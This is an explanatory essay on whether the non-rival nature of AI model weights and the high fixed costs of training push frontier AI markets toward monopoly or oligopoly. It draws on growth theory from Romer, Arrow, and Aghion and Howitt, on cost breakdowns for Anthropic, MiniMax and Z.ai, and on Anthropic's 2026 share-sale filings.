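# Non-rival model weights and the pull toward concentrated AI markets

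## The question and the argument in steps

A company that builds an advanced artificial intelligence (AI) system spends a great deal of money before it can serve any customers. The result is a computer file, which the company can copy cheaply and run at the same time in as many data centers as it can rent or build. Economists and lawyers disagree about how this affects the market for the most capable systems. Some expect the market to shrink to one supplier or a few, as happened with railways and electric grids. Others expect imitators to keep arriving a few months behind with much cheaper systems. The number of suppliers affects prices, how well governments can oversee AI, how much influence suppliers have over their own rules, and how much stops working when one of them fails.

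Narechania and Sitaraman (2024), in *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence*, argue that a small oligopoly already controls the technology beneath most AI products and that governments should regulate it early. Korinek and Vipra (2024), in *Concentrating Intelligence*, argue that competition is fierce now but that economies of scale may concentrate the market later. Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly*, think imitation is too quick and cheap for a monopoly to form, and they would leave the market alone for now.

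### Weights, training and inference

The dispute is mostly about large language models, which produce text by repeatedly predicting what is likely to come next. In Narechania and Sitaraman's example, such a model rates "and Jill" or "of spades" as likely to follow the word "Jack", and "of rakes" as unlikely. It computes these ratings from its weights, the billions of numbers stored inside it.

Training sets the weights. A developer runs huge amounts of text through the model and gradually adjusts the weights so that its predictions improve. GPT-3, an early model from OpenAI (the company behind ChatGPT), learned from 300 billion tokens, which are snippets of text about four characters long. Developers now add a phase in which the model attempts problems with checkable solutions, and they reinforce whatever led to correct answers. The finished weights are stored in a file, and anyone with that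 file, some code and enough chips can run the model.

Running a model to answer a request is called inference. Every answer uses up computing time, and the amount per answer has been rising. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, developers still train larger models but have also gained a lot of capability by letting systems use more computing power on intermediate steps before the final answer.

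A frontier model is one of the most capable models at a given date. OpenAI's GPT-4 was the only frontier model in 2023, but Korinek and Vipra report that by November 2024 sixteen laboratories had models that outranked the original GPT-4 on a popular leaderboard where people vote for the better of two answers.

Developers also differ in whether they release their weights. OpenAI keeps the weights of its leading models on servers it controls and sells the models' output. Meta published the weights of its Llama models for others to download, which is what "open weights" means. A developer that keeps its weights private can cut off a customer, but one that publishes them mostly cannot.

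### Fixed, sunk, marginal and average cost

A medicine illustrates the cost terms. Suppose a company spends $1 billion finding a drug and proving that it works, then $2 making each pack. The $1 billion is a fixed cost because it is the same whether the company sells one pack or a billion. Most of it, such as the spending on clinical trials, is also sunk, meaning the company could not get it back by leaving the business. A laboratory building is a fixed cost that isn't sunk, because the company could sell it. The $2 is the marginal cost, the cost of one more pack. Average cost is total cost divided by the number of packs, and it falls as sales grow, from $1,002 at a million packs to $12 at 100 million and $3 at a billion.

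If a second company develops its own equally good drug and the two split a market of 100 million packs, each spends $1.1 billion. The average pack then costs $22 to supply instead of $12, because the research has been paid for twice.

An AI model fits this pattern fairly well. The weights are like the formula, training is like the research and the trials, and inference is like making the packs. Korinek and Vipra count three costs: a large fixed cost for the main training, a much smaller fixed cost for adapting the model to each area of use, and a low variable cost for running it. They cite an estimate that the computing used to train Google's Gemini Ultra in 2023 cost $130 million. In late 2024, OpenAI charged $1 per 100,000 tokens for text from GPT-4o, which they took to be close to the cost of producing the text.

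The fixed cost has grown quickly. The research group Epoch AI, cited in *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026), estimates that the hardware and energy cost of a frontier model's final training run has grown by a factor of about 2.4 a year since 2016. On that trend, a single run would cost more than $1 billion by 2027. These figures exclude the trial runs that come before the final one.

The comparison with medicine fails because AI developers have weaker protection from competitors. A patent stops other companies from making the same drug. Secrecy keeps rivals from copying an AI developer's weights, but it does not stop them from training a model that is just as good. Most of the disagreement about AI monopoly is directly or indirectly about how hard it is to train such a model.

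### From a copyable file to a concentrated market

*AI and the Economy* (2026) gives a typical short version of the argument for concentration: training requires heavy upfront investment, but serving more users costs little, so average cost falls with output and AI-intensive industries tend toward concentration. The full argument has more steps, and some are much more certain than others.

1. Weights are non-rival: one person's use of them does not reduce what is left for anyone else.
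2. Production with them therefore shows increasing returns, so that doubling all inputs more than doubles output, and a developer can pay for training only if it charges more than marginal cost.
3. The fixed cost is so large against the market that one firm, or very few, can serve that market most cheaply.
4. Rivals cannot soon match the leader at low cost.
5. So the market ends with one firm or a few.

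Hardly anyone disputes premise 1 as long as it refers only to the weights file. The chips that run the model are rival, since a chip busy with one request is not free for another. Korinek and Vipra draw the standard conclusion that, once a model exists, giving it away benefits users most. Growth theorists worked out the general case for ideas and designs decades ago.

That efficient price is a problem for whoever paid for the training. Banerjee and Wang (2026), in *The Reverse Big Push*, write the developer's decision as a single condition. Let *p* be the price per unit of use, *c* the marginal cost, *U* the total use expected over the model's life (with later use discounted) and *F* the cost of training. The developer trains the model only if

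(*p* − *c*) × *U* ≥ *F*.

If a model costs $1 billion to train and earns a margin of $5 on every million tokens, it has to sell 200 trillion tokens to break even. If competition drives the price down to marginal cost, the margin is zero and no volume is enough. This reasoning is sound, but it assumes that selling use of the model is the only way to pay for training. Meta earns its money from advertising, so it could give Llama away without undercutting its main business.

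Serious disagreement starts at premise 3. Economists call a market a natural monopoly when one firm can supply it more cheaply than two or more could. A high fixed cost alone does not create one, because the cost must be high relative to everything else. Narechania and Sitaraman think training is so expensive that the number of foundation models (general models that others adapt to particular uses) may be "quite limited" for any class of application. Narechania's earlier *Machine Learning as Natural Monopoly* (2022) made a more cautious claim that covered only some applications, mainly those with especially high development and computing costs and strong network effects (where a product improves as more people use it).

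Goldstein and Salib answer with rough figures for OpenAI: about $1 billion to train a model, perhaps $5 billion to run it for all its users, and over $10 billion in revenue. A rival that trained an equally good model and took half the customers would raise the industry's total cost from $6 billion to $7 billion. The second drug company raised total cost from $1.2 billion to $2.2 billion. Both rivals duplicate $1 billion of spending, but for AI that looks like a tolerable price for having a competitor.

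The $1 billion figure is the weak point, because it rests on speculation about GPT-5 and leaves out the cost of the research behind it. *Sovereign by necessity?* calls the training run "only the visible tip" of what it costs to compete. If the true fixed cost were $5 billion, a second firm would raise the total from $10 billion to $15 billion, which is much closer to the drug example. Korinek and Vipra add that rising training costs reduce the number of firms a market of a given size can support, while better models make the market bigger. They don't predict whether costs or the market will grow faster.

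Premise 4 is about time. Goldstein and Salib rest much of their case on fast following, which is matching an earlier frontier model some months later at much lower cost. Their main example is the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek, whose V3 model far outperformed GPT-4 and cost just over $5 million to train, not counting earlier research, compared with more than $100 million for GPT-4. If that pattern holds, the leader has only a short time to earn back its spending.

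There are two main reasons to think it might not hold. The first is a loop in which more users bring more data, more data makes a better model, and a better model brings more users. Narechania takes this loop seriously, while Goldstein and Salib give it little weight. Korinek and Vipra call it material and suggest data sharing as a remedy, but they do not count user data as the main source of better models. The second reason is harder to dismiss. A laboratory with the best model can use it to build the next one, and Korinek and Vipra describe how this could keep widening its lead, ending in "a large monopoly".

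Premise 4 matters more than its place in the list suggests. If the leader's advantage is self-reinforcing, the market can concentrate even when several firms could easily afford a training run. If followers can catch up cheaply, entering slightly behind the frontier costs little, and premise 3 fails for every buyer content with a model a few months old. That probably includes most buyers who want help drafting routine emails, but it may not include a firm whose competitors use the newest model to write software.

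### Monopoly, a few firms, and market power

The phrase "one firm or a few" in step 5 covers two different results, but people in this debate often treat them as the same and take both as proof of high prices. A monopoly is a market with one seller. Concentration is the degree to which a few firms hold the sales. Market power is the ability to keep price above marginal cost. Goldstein and Salib say that market power occurs when one firm or a small handful controls the whole market, so by their definition a market with few firms always has it.

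The early AI market was highly concentrated, but its sellers seemed unable to charge much. At the end of 2023, OpenAI's models, sold by OpenAI and its investor Microsoft, accounted for 69% of spending on generative AI. Yet Korinek and Vipra note that in the following year, many observers thought the leading laboratories' prices barely covered their variable costs. This is close to Bertrand competition, in which sellers of near-identical goods undercut one another until price falls to marginal cost.

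Falling prices are weaker evidence of competition than they look, though. The OECD, an organization of mostly rich countries, tracked the cheapest model at each level of quality and found better performance at much lower prices in April 2026 than in January 2025. A competitive market would produce that result, but so could a monopolist whose costs were falling even faster than its prices. Telling the two apart requires knowing the profit margin, which outsiders rarely see.

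A price gap is ambiguous in a similar way. According to Silicon Continent's *Three theses on AI value capture*, the most used Chinese open-weight model cost $1.15 per million tokens of output in 2026, against $25 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The commentary argues that the cheap models limit what the frontier laboratories can charge. If so, the limit is high, because some customers pay more than twenty times as much for something they cannot get from the cheap model. Some of the price difference may come from market power, and some may come from the higher cost of running the more expensive model.

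Sellers can also have market power in a market with many competitors, if their products differ enough. Some people prefer the manner of Anthropic's Claude and others prefer ChatGPT, and neither group will switch over a small price difference. Many people use both. Chan, Fukushima and Sengupta (2026), in *Antitrust Similarities and Differences Between Browser Competition and AI Competition*, contrast this use of several products with web browsers, where people stuck to one, and think it makes a winner-take-all result less likely.

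Zero market power can't be the benchmark either, because under Premise 2, developers must price above marginal cost to fund the next model unless they have another source of money. A margin on inference therefore doesn't prove that something has gone wrong. It is more useful to ask whether the margin is much larger than training requires and whether it lasts.

### Why the number of firms matters for safety

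The second argument assumes that the market does concentrate. Concentration would affect safety oversight, meaning the ability of governments and outside experts to check what developers build. It would also affect regulatory capture, in which regulation comes to serve the regulated firms instead of the public. Finally, it would affect resilience, because if much of the economy runs on the same model, any fault in it is present everywhere it is used.

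Whether the overall effect is good or bad is disputed, sometimes within a single paper. In an earlier study, *Market concentration implications of foundation models*, Vipra and Korinek (2023) listed growing regulatory capture and systemic risk among the dangers of concentration. They also listed the benefit that a firm without close rivals has less reason to rush products out and skimp on safety research. In their later paper, they warn that making the market more competitive "may squarely collide" with safety regulation, since publishing weights helps competition but is dangerous if the model itself is. Narechania and Sitaraman put more weight on the harms. They worry about critical infrastructure that depends on a single company or location, and about political influence that grows while governments wait to act.

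These effects also depend on different features of the market. Oversight depends largely on how many organizations can build a frontier model, and resilience on how many users rely on the same one. Capture depends on political weight, which does not require market power. Goldstein and Salib sketch a future, around 2045, in which four AI companies each take in $10 trillion a year and competition holds their profit margins to about 1%. On their account, none of the four has market power. A regulator would still face four companies that had each automated roughly 1.5% of the world economy.

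## Non-rival model weights and increasing returns

The argument for concentration starts from premise 1, that one person's use of a model's weights leaves just as much for everyone else. Decades ago, economists trying to explain why living standards keep rising worked out what follows from this for designs, recipes and other ideas. Their theory explains why a developer cannot recover the cost of training by selling at marginal cost. Concluding that there will be a single seller takes further assumptions, and the economists who built the theory made different ones.

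### Rival and excludable goods

Romer (1990), in *Endogenous Technological Change*, sorts goods by two properties. A good is rival if one person's use of it prevents anyone else's, and excludable if its owner can prevent others from using it. Whether a good is rival depends only on technology, but excludability also depends on the law, so a company can protect a computer program by encrypting it or by suing people who copy it.

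Romer's main example of a non-rival good is a design for a new product, which ten factories can use at once. He contrasts it with the ability to add, which belongs to a particular person who can be in only one place at a time. Teaching a second person to add costs as much as teaching the first.

| | Excludable | Not excludable |
|---|---|---|
| **Rival** | A chip; an engineer's skill | A parking space that nobody can afford to guard |
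| **Non-rival** | Weights behind a paid service; a private dataset | Open weights; a published algorithm; a public dataset |

The developer chooses which cell of the bottom row its weights fall in. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (2025, updated 2026) describes two developers that moved in opposite directions. Meta published the weights of its Llama models through 2025 but kept those of its 2026 model, Muse Spark, private. OpenAI kept its flagship weights private but published those of a separate family, gpt-oss.

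Customers of a paid service buy inference and never receive the weights. Inference is rival because it occupies chips. *AI and the Economy* classes AI as a form of capital, like machinery, that is unusually cheap to replicate, though this low cost applies to the weights and not to the chips.

An engineer's skill can become non-rival once a company writes it down. *No Last Mile* (2026), a theory of the market for human work that improves AI systems, describes how a company turns experts' unwritten judgment into scoring guides, tests and lists of exceptions. The expert can still handle only one case at a time, but the company can apply the written version to as many cases as it likes.

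Model weights are non-rival, even though each copy of the file takes up space on a disk or in a chip's memory. *Growth and Ideas* (Jones 2004) makes the same distinction for blueprints. Each paper copy is a rival input, like the workers and the machines, but the information on it is not. Romer adds that copying need not be free, as long as it costs a trivial amount compared with creating the original. Copying a weights file easily meets that condition when the training run cost $100 million.

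### Romer's replication argument

Let *A* stand for the stock of ideas and *X* for the rival inputs, such as workers, buildings and machines. Output is then

*Y* = *F*(*A*, *X*).

To double its output, a company can build a second factory exactly like the first and hire an identical set of workers. It does not need a second design. So for any multiple λ greater than 1,

*F*(*A*, λ*X*) = λ*F*(*A*, *X*).

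Economists call this constant returns to scale in *X*. If better ideas are worth anything, multiplying *A* by λ as well produces more than that:

*F*(λ*A*, λ*X*) > λ*F*(*A*, *X*).

This is increasing returns in *A* and *X* together. Romer illustrates it with a maker of hard disks. The company spends 10,000 engineering hours designing a 20-megabyte drive, and makes 100,000 drives a year with a $10 million factory and 100 workers, for a total of 2 million megabytes of storage. (Romer printed "trillion megabytes", apparently meaning bytes.) A second factory and another 100 workers double the total to 4 million. If the company had also doubled the design time to 20,000 hours and produced a 30-megabyte drive, the two factories would make 6 million megabytes, three times the original output from twice the inputs.

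The same arithmetic applies to a language model. Say a laboratory's chips attempt 10,000 customer tasks a day and the model completes half of them, or 5,000. Doubling the chips raises that to 10,000. If the laboratory also doubles its training budget, and the better model completes three-quarters of the tasks it attempts, the total is 15,000. Epoch AI uses the same reasoning in a fuller model of training once and serving many copies. The gains from better training end when the language model completes every task it attempts, so returns increase only up to that point.

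The trouble comes when the company has to pay for all this. In a perfectly competitive market, each input earns its marginal product, the value of the extra output that one more unit of it brings. Differentiating the constant-returns equation with respect to λ, and then setting λ to 1, gives a case of Euler's theorem:

*X* · ∂*F*/∂*X* = *F*(*A*, *X*).

The left side is what the workers and the owners of buildings and machines earn together, and the right side is everything the company produces. Nothing is left to pay for *A*, so a company that also paid for *A* at its marginal product would owe more than its whole output.

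Suppose interest on the $10 million factory is $1 million a year and the 100 workers earn $30,000 each. The drives then cost $4 million a year to make, or $40 apiece. At a price of $40, all the revenue goes to lenders and workers. If the engineers cost $50 an hour, the company has also spent $500,000 on the design, which it could recover by selling 100,000 drives at $45. Charging the extra $5 takes market power, and by premise 2 an AI developer needs some too.

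Competitive firms sometimes earn more than their running costs, and economists once hoped this could pay for research. When chips are scarce, for instance, a laboratory that owns many of them can charge far more than its electricity bill without having a monopoly. Romer relied on a version of this idea in 1986 but had rejected it by 1990, because the extra income is what the scarce rival input is worth. The laboratory could earn the same by renting out its chips. If it trains a model and then earns only that rental value, it would have been better off not training.

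In *Paul Romer*, a review of Romer's work, Jones (2019) describes two ways growth economists dealt with the problem. One is to assume that knowledge is a free by-product of something else, as when factory workers find better methods while making the product. That fits AI badly, because developers train frontier models deliberately. The other is imperfect competition, in which sellers charge more than marginal cost. Some models from the 1960s used a third solution, in which the government pays for the knowledge.

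Meta's free release of Llama still fits the argument, because profits from its market power in advertising paid for the weights. An advertising business that could only just cover its own costs would have had nothing to spend on Llama.

Non-rival weights pull a market toward concentration only when their developer excludes others from using them. Imagine that fifty cloud companies download the same open weights. Any of them that doubles its chips doubles its output, so each has constant returns, and the weights give a large host no cost advantage over a small one. The economy as a whole still has increasing returns, because a single training run serves all fifty. When a developer keeps the weights private, it gets the increasing returns itself, and its average cost falls as its sales grow.

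A developer that releases open weights can still have some market power. Alibaba, for example, publishes models and charges to host them on its own cloud. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* points out that a company that adapts one family of models builds up know-how specific to that family, which makes staying cheaper than switching.

Jones also concludes from economy-wide increasing returns that income per person depends on the total stock of ideas, because people do not have to divide the stock among themselves. One more computer makes one worker more productive, while a better spreadsheet program helps everyone who uses spreadsheets. The loss to society from keeping people away from a useful model therefore grows with the number of people who could use it.

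### Arrow's dilemma

Kenneth Arrow had earlier described this as a conflict between using ideas well and producing them. In *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention* (1962), he argued that an invention, once it exists, should be free to everyone apart from the cost of passing it on. But at that price, nobody has a financial reason to invent. A market economy gets around this by letting inventors charge for their inventions, and the more they charge, the less people use what they invented.

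Suppose a million tokens cost $1 to produce and sell for $6. A student who values them at $3 won't buy them, and society loses the $2 by which their value exceeds their cost. If the developer had to charge only $1, the student would buy them, but the developer would earn nothing toward the cost of training and so would not have built the model.

Arrow also saw that information is hard to sell. Any buyer can reproduce it cheaply and become a competitor, so without legal protection the inventor can keep a secure monopoly only by using the information rather than selling it. Arrow thought this would often be wasteful, since others might make better use of it. A paid AI service partly avoids the waste, because a customer such as a hospital can apply the model to its own problems without holding the weights. He pointed out, too, that buyers cannot judge information until they have it, and by then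 they no longer need to pay. AI developers can let customers try a few questions first, which shows the model's quality without giving away the weights. Arrow doubted that any protection would be complete, because using information tends to reveal it and employees take it with them to other firms.

Arrow concluded that the government, or another body that does not need to make a profit, should finance research. But public money does not guarantee several developers. Charles Hitch, an economist at the RAND Corporation, gave an example in a comment printed with Arrow's chapter. Before the Second World War, aircraft companies built rival prototypes at their own expense, and the winner got the US Army's production contract. By the time Hitch was writing, developing a new aircraft or missile cost between $500 million and $2 billion, and the Air Force usually picked the winner from drawings. The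 chosen company then faced no competition. If a government paid for frontier models, high development costs could likewise lead it to fund only one developer.

### Many sellers side by side, or one leader at a time

So some seller has to charge more than marginal cost, unless public money covers the cost of development. Romer's argument does not settle how many sellers there will be. His own model has very many small monopolists. Inventors design new kinds of machine, and each design carries a patent that never expires, so the patent holder is the only seller of that machine and charges a markup. But anyone may invent another machine, and firms bid for new designs until the price of a design equals all the future profit it will bring. As a result, no monopolist earns more than a normal return on its investment. Romer knew of an earlier model in which a single monopolist does the research,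 but thought it hard to apply to a whole economy.

Philippe Aghion and Peter Howitt published a different model in 1992. Research firms race to improve the same product, and the market has one seller at a time. The winner earns monopoly profits until another firm makes the next improvement, and then it earns nothing. Economists call this creative destruction.

The difference shows up in the profit that a seller needs. Let *P* be the cost of one successful invention, *r* the interest rate and μ the chance per year that a better product replaces it. To break even, the seller's yearly profit before research costs must be

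π = (*r* + μ) × *P*.

In Romer's model, designs never become obsolete, so μ is zero. At 10% interest, a design that costs $1 billion has to bring in $100 million a year. If designs are replaced once a year on average, μ is 1 and the same design has to bring in $1.1 billion a year. A leader that expects to be overtaken soon needs high margins to recover its costs, so a high margin in a fast-moving market is weak evidence of lasting monopoly.

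Arrow had already given a reason why leading firms lose their position. If a firm earns $2 billion a year from its current model and could earn $3 billion from a better one, it gains $1 billion by inventing it, while a newcomer that took over the market would gain the full $3 billion. The monopolist has less to gain because it would mostly be replacing its own profits. In Aghion and Howitt's basic growth model, the leader does no research at all for this reason. The argument depends on newcomers being free to enter. Arrow considered a temporary monopoly that others could overturn closer to competition than to monopoly.

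The old model can also hold prices down. If a new model does twice as much useful work per token, and the displaced developer cuts the old model's price to its marginal cost of $1 per million tokens, nobody will pay more than $2 per million for the new one. The leader could set its price without regard to the old model only if the improvement were much larger.

AI partly resembles both models. In 2023 GPT-4 had no equal, and then the lead began to change hands, as in Aghion and Howitt's account. Korinek and Vipra describe Anthropic briefly taking the top of the leaderboard in March 2024 and Google DeepMind displacing an OpenAI model in early August. OpenAI more than once released an update shortly after losing first place. Elon Musk's xAI reached the top three within 17 months of its founding. Other facts do not fit that account. Leaders kept doing research, and OpenAI updated GPT-4 seven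 times in under 20 months and cut the cost of producing a given amount of text by 92%. Overtaken laboratories also kept selling alongside the new leaders, more like the firms in Romer's model, though their products were far more alike than those firms' products.

The market looks most like a succession of leaders in which the losers stay in business and try again. It could still become a lasting monopoly if followers could no longer catch up. In both models, inventors can build on everything that came before. In Romer's, a patent on a widget stops others from making it, but they can still read the patent and learn from it. An AI developer that works in secret does not have to share what it has learned with its rivals.

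Jones's simplest growth model gives a way to think about what secrecy does. The number of new ideas per year is

d*A*/d*t* = ν × *L* × *A*^φ,

where *L* is the number of researchers, ν is a constant, and φ captures how existing knowledge affects the search for more. If φ is positive, earlier discoveries make researchers more productive. If it is negative, ideas are like fish in a pond, and the easy ones went first. Jones wrote the equation for a whole economy, but it can also describe two laboratories that share nothing with each other. If both have equally many and equally good researchers, the one behind retraces the path of the one ahead and reaches every point on it the same number of months later. This is true whatever φ is.

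On these assumptions, secrecy preserves a lead but does not lengthen it. The leader pulls further ahead only by spending more on research than its rival, perhaps because more customers are funding it. Using its own models to do research does not change the length of the lead, because the follower will have equally good models when it reaches the same stage. But if progress speeds up, the gap between what the two laboratories' models can do grows even if the lag stays at six months.

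### Data that firms keep to themselves

Secret data could give a laboratory a similar advantage. Jones and Tonetti (2019), in *Nonrivalry and the Economics of Data*, distinguish data from ideas. An idea is a set of instructions for making something, while data are other information that can help in making it. The software that drives a car is an idea, and the sensor readings used to train it are data. By this definition, a model's weights are an idea and its training text is data. Both are non-rival. For example, any number of developers can train on the same million labeled images.

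But data may be easier to keep private. Engineers who change jobs take what they know with them, but they cannot memorize the records of 10,000 cars. Jones and Tonetti observe that the basic method of machine learning is public, but each carmaker guards its own driving data.

Firms have a reason to guard data they could sell, because a buyer might use the data to build a better product and push them out of the market. Jones and Tonetti give the example of software that helps doctors recognize skin cancer. If each hospital trains its own version only on its patients, every version is worse than one trained on all patients in the country. But a hospital may gain too little from selling its images to be willing to share them.

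In their basic model, hoarding data can reduce output. Each company's data come partly from its own customers and partly from other companies, and more data make its workers more productive. Suppose there are ten companies, each company's own data and other companies' data count equally, and the exponent that measures the importance of data is 0.1. If the companies share everything, each has eleven times as much data for every unit it sells as it would if they all hoarded, and it produces about 30% more with the same workers. This gain depends heavily on the exponent, and a higher value would make it larger.

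Jones and Tonetti favor giving consumers ownership of their data. Consumers would weigh their privacy against the money they could earn by selling the data, and since they could sell the same data to every company, no firm could keep it exclusive. In many of their numerical examples, consumer ownership comes close to the best possible outcome. Banning companies from selling data protects privacy, but it can do more harm than letting them hoard data because it prevents the sharing that makes data valuable.

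Hoarded data protect a leader less when the benefit of additional data shrinks quickly. Jones and Tonetti cite research on Amazon's sales forecasts, which improved with the square root of the number of weeks of data on a product. At that rate, doubling the improvement takes four times the data. Pooling data from more products in the same category barely helped. If training a language model works the same way, a rival with a quarter of the leader's private data may not be far behind.

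### Stolen weights, scarce chips and near-identical models

Thomas Jefferson wrote in 1813 that someone could light a candle from his without leaving him with less light. Similarly, unlike stolen chips, stolen weights remain available to the laboratory they were taken from, which can serve its customers as before and loses only its exclusivity. The thief skips training, the expensive part of the business. Epoch AI reports that training commonly takes tens of thousands of graphics processing units (GPUs, the chips that do most AI computing), while running one copy takes only a few dozen.

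The owner's loss from stolen weights depends on how the thief uses them. If the thief sells a competing service, and the owner's margin falls from $5 to $1 per million tokens on sales of 200 trillion tokens, the owner's income above marginal cost falls from $1 billion to $200 million. If an intelligence service steals the weights and uses the model privately, the owner's sales might not fall at all. Publishing the weights would make them permanently open, and dozens of new suppliers could then enter the market.

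A laboratory may also have too few chips to meet demand for its model. Suppose it has 1,000 GPUs and each running copy needs 40. It can run 25 copies, and once they are all busy, customers compete for chips. The weights are still non-rival, though the chip shortage can make them look rival. If the laboratory doubled its chips, it could run 50 copies without any new training. If it shared the weights with a company that had spare chips, both could run the model at full speed.

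The laboratory might still refuse to lend the weights, because the other company could copy them, as Arrow's buyers would. Customers would then go without a service that the other company had the chips to provide. If only one set of machines could run a particular model, its weights would be like Romer's ability to add, useful in only one place at a time, and the increasing returns would exist only in theory.

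The theory's hardest case is two laboratories that separately train near-identical models. Each can keep its own weights secret, but neither can stop the other from selling the same capability. Romer's model leaves this case out by assuming that new products are never close substitutes for old ones. The AI market came close to this case in 2024. Korinek and Vipra calculate from leaderboard scores that users would prefer an answer from OpenAI's best model to one from Google's best model only 55.3% of the time.

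In the model in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026), providers that face no friction undercut each other until none gains from serving clients, and then they leave the market. Two laboratories that each spent $1 billion on training would both lose all of it. A laboratory that expected this would not train a matching model, so the one that had already trained could set whatever price it liked. Non-rival weights could therefore lead to monopoly even though several laboratories could afford to train them. The risk arises when products are too similar, so the differences that lead some people to Claude and others to ChatGPT leave room for more sellers.

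Laboratories kept training new models in 2024 despite thin margins and the threat of a price war. Korinek and Vipra argue that so many companies entered because they expected far larger rewards later.

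## Which costs of AI are fixed and which grow with use

A developer that keeps its weights private can spread the cost of creating them over everything it sells. The advantage this gives a large developer over a small one depends on what share of spending is fixed and how soon the developer has to spend that money again on the next model. Outsiders used to guess at both, but since January 2026 several AI developers have published accounts to sell shares to the public, and those accounts allow rough estimates.

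### Research, training and serving

A developer's fixed costs go well beyond training. They include running experiments, buying or generating data, testing the model, and paying the staff who do this work. Inference is the main cost that grows with use, but customer support and payments to cloud companies that resell the model also grow.

Epoch AI has sorted three developers' spending this way. Its figures for Anthropic come from press reports of the company's projections. Its figures for MiniMax and Z.ai, two much smaller Chinese developers, come from documents they published before listing their shares in Hong Kong.

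| Millions of dollars | Anthropic, 2025 | MiniMax, January to September 2025 | Z.ai, January to June 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 4,500 | 53 | 27 |
| Computing for research and training | 4,100 | 142 | 183 |
| Computing for inference | 2,700 | 38 | 9 |
| Staff | 2,900 (includes other costs) | 48 | 72 |
| Other costs | | 86 | 48 |
| Total spending | 9,700 | 314 | 312 |

Inference made up 28% of Anthropic's spending, 12% of MiniMax's and 3% of Z.ai's. If all other spending counts as fixed, Anthropic had $7 billion of fixed costs in 2025. It kept 40 cents of each dollar of revenue after paying for inference, so it needed $17.5 billion in revenue to break even and had about a quarter of that.

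Only a small part of spending on research computing goes to the training runs that produce released models. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) puts the share at 9.6% for OpenAI in 2024, 22.6% for MiniMax and 12.3% for Z.ai. OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research computing in 2024, including about $500 million on final runs. The rest paid for trial runs at various sizes, synthetic training data, basic research and models OpenAI never released.

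The two Chinese companies disclosed their total research computing but not the cost of each run. Denain and Wu estimated those costs from the number of calculations each model needed. They assumed that chip time cost $1.50 to $3.00 an hour and used a range of values for how busy the chips were. The results are approximate, and MiniMax's share is especially uncertain because it includes a guess at the cost of a video model. Without that model, the share drops to about 12%.

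Goldstein and Salib's $1 billion training cost leaves out other research computing, which would come to more than $9 billion at OpenAI's ratio. Not all of that belongs to a single model, since an experiment can improve several later ones, but a rival starting from nothing would have to repeat much of the work or learn the results from someone else.

A follower should need fewer experiments, because it can see which of the leader's ideas worked, and so should spend a larger share of its spending on final runs. MiniMax fits this prediction but Z.ai does not, and Denain and Wu think three companies are too few to settle the matter. Epoch AI concludes more firmly elsewhere that borrowing ideas has not removed the need to experiment, since MiniMax and Z.ai both still spend far more on experiments than on final runs.

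### How average cost falls with sales

Suppose a developer spends $5 billion on research and training for a model, and pays $2 for the computing behind every million tokens it sells. The average cost per token then depends on how many tokens the model produces before the developer replaces it.

| Tokens sold over the model's life | Fixed cost per million | Inference per million | Average cost per million |
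|---|---|---|---|
| 10^14 | $50.00 | $2.00 | $52.00 |
| 10^15 | $5.00 | $2.00 | $7.00 |
| 10^16 | $0.50 | $2.00 | $2.50 |
| 10^17 | $0.05 | $2.00 | $2.05 |

A developer that sells 10^16 tokens has a large cost advantage over one that sells a tenth as many. At a price of $3 per million tokens, the larger firm would make a profit while the smaller one would lose $4 per million. If both grow tenfold, the gap between their average costs shrinks from $4.50 to 45 cents per million tokens, and a price of $3 covers the costs of both. Average cost never falls below $2, so once sales are large enough, further growth adds little cost advantage.

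The example leaves out several complications. Developers pay for computing in ways that make inference look like a fixed cost, they replace their models quickly, and newer models use more tokens for each task.

### Anthropic's accounts

Anthropic filed to sell shares in October 2026 and amended the filing on November 2 to add its results for July to September. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that revenue for the quarter was $16,956 million, up from $1,382 million a year earlier. Sacra, a research firm that covers private companies, reports that compute and infrastructure costs were $9,863 million, or 58 cents for each dollar of revenue, up from 48 cents the quarter before.

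That expense line does not separate training from serving. Sacra notes that it includes spending beyond answering customers' requests, so subtracting it from revenue does not give the profit on inference. The computing that served customers therefore cost at most 58 cents per dollar of revenue, and possibly much less.

The filing also omits the figures that would show marginal cost. Strauss and O'Reilly (2026), in *Anthropic Needs to Disclose Its Tokenomics Before Its IPO*, note that it gives neither the number of tokens Anthropic processed nor the revenue or cost per token. It also leaves out how much of the contracted computing capacity has been delivered or is in use. American oil companies must report how much they pump, the average price they receive and the average cost of producing a barrel, and Strauss and O'Reilly want similar rules for AI developers.

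Anthropic has also committed to buy far more computing than it now uses. The November 2 amendment listed $895.4 billion in purchase commitments and leases, nearly all for compute and infrastructure. An amendment eight days later raised the total to $900.9 billion, with $70.7 billion due in the 12 months after September 30, 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic's $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). That one-year amount is more than seven times what the company spent on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter.

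### Contracts, chips and short-lived models

Anthropic typically arranges its computing capacity 12 to 18 months ahead. Strauss and O'Reilly compare this to an airline leasing aircraft, which it has to pay for whether or not it fills the seats. Anthropic's customers, however, can leave at any time, according to Kahn (2026) in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*.

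Inference can be a fixed cost over a few months even though it grows with use over a few years. When a developer has idle chips under contract, answering one more request costs it almost nothing. When all its chips are busy, one more request may require renting capacity at short notice, which costs far more than capacity arranged in advance. Anthropic's accounts show both situations. In the second quarter of 2026, its revenue rose 144% from the previous quarter while its compute costs rose 64%, and it made an operating profit of $974 million. In the third quarter, revenue rose 47% and compute costs rose 77%. The company spent $5 billion on short-term capacity and had an operating loss of $567 million.

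The $2 in the example is the long-run cost per million tokens, once a developer has had time to match its capacity to its sales. A price war in a year with many idle chips could push prices well below that.

Chips also make some of the spending on training recoverable. The chip time used in a training run is sunk, but the developer can later use the same chips to serve customers. A developer short of customers can use its chips for research or rent them out. Epoch AI reports that SpaceX, which also develops AI models, now rents some of its data-center capacity to outside customers, including Anthropic and Google.

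A $900 billion commitment is therefore mostly a bet on demand for computing in general, and only a small part of it is a bet on any one model. It could still go badly wrong if demand fell across the industry, because Anthropic would have trouble reselling the spare capacity at the price it had agreed to pay.

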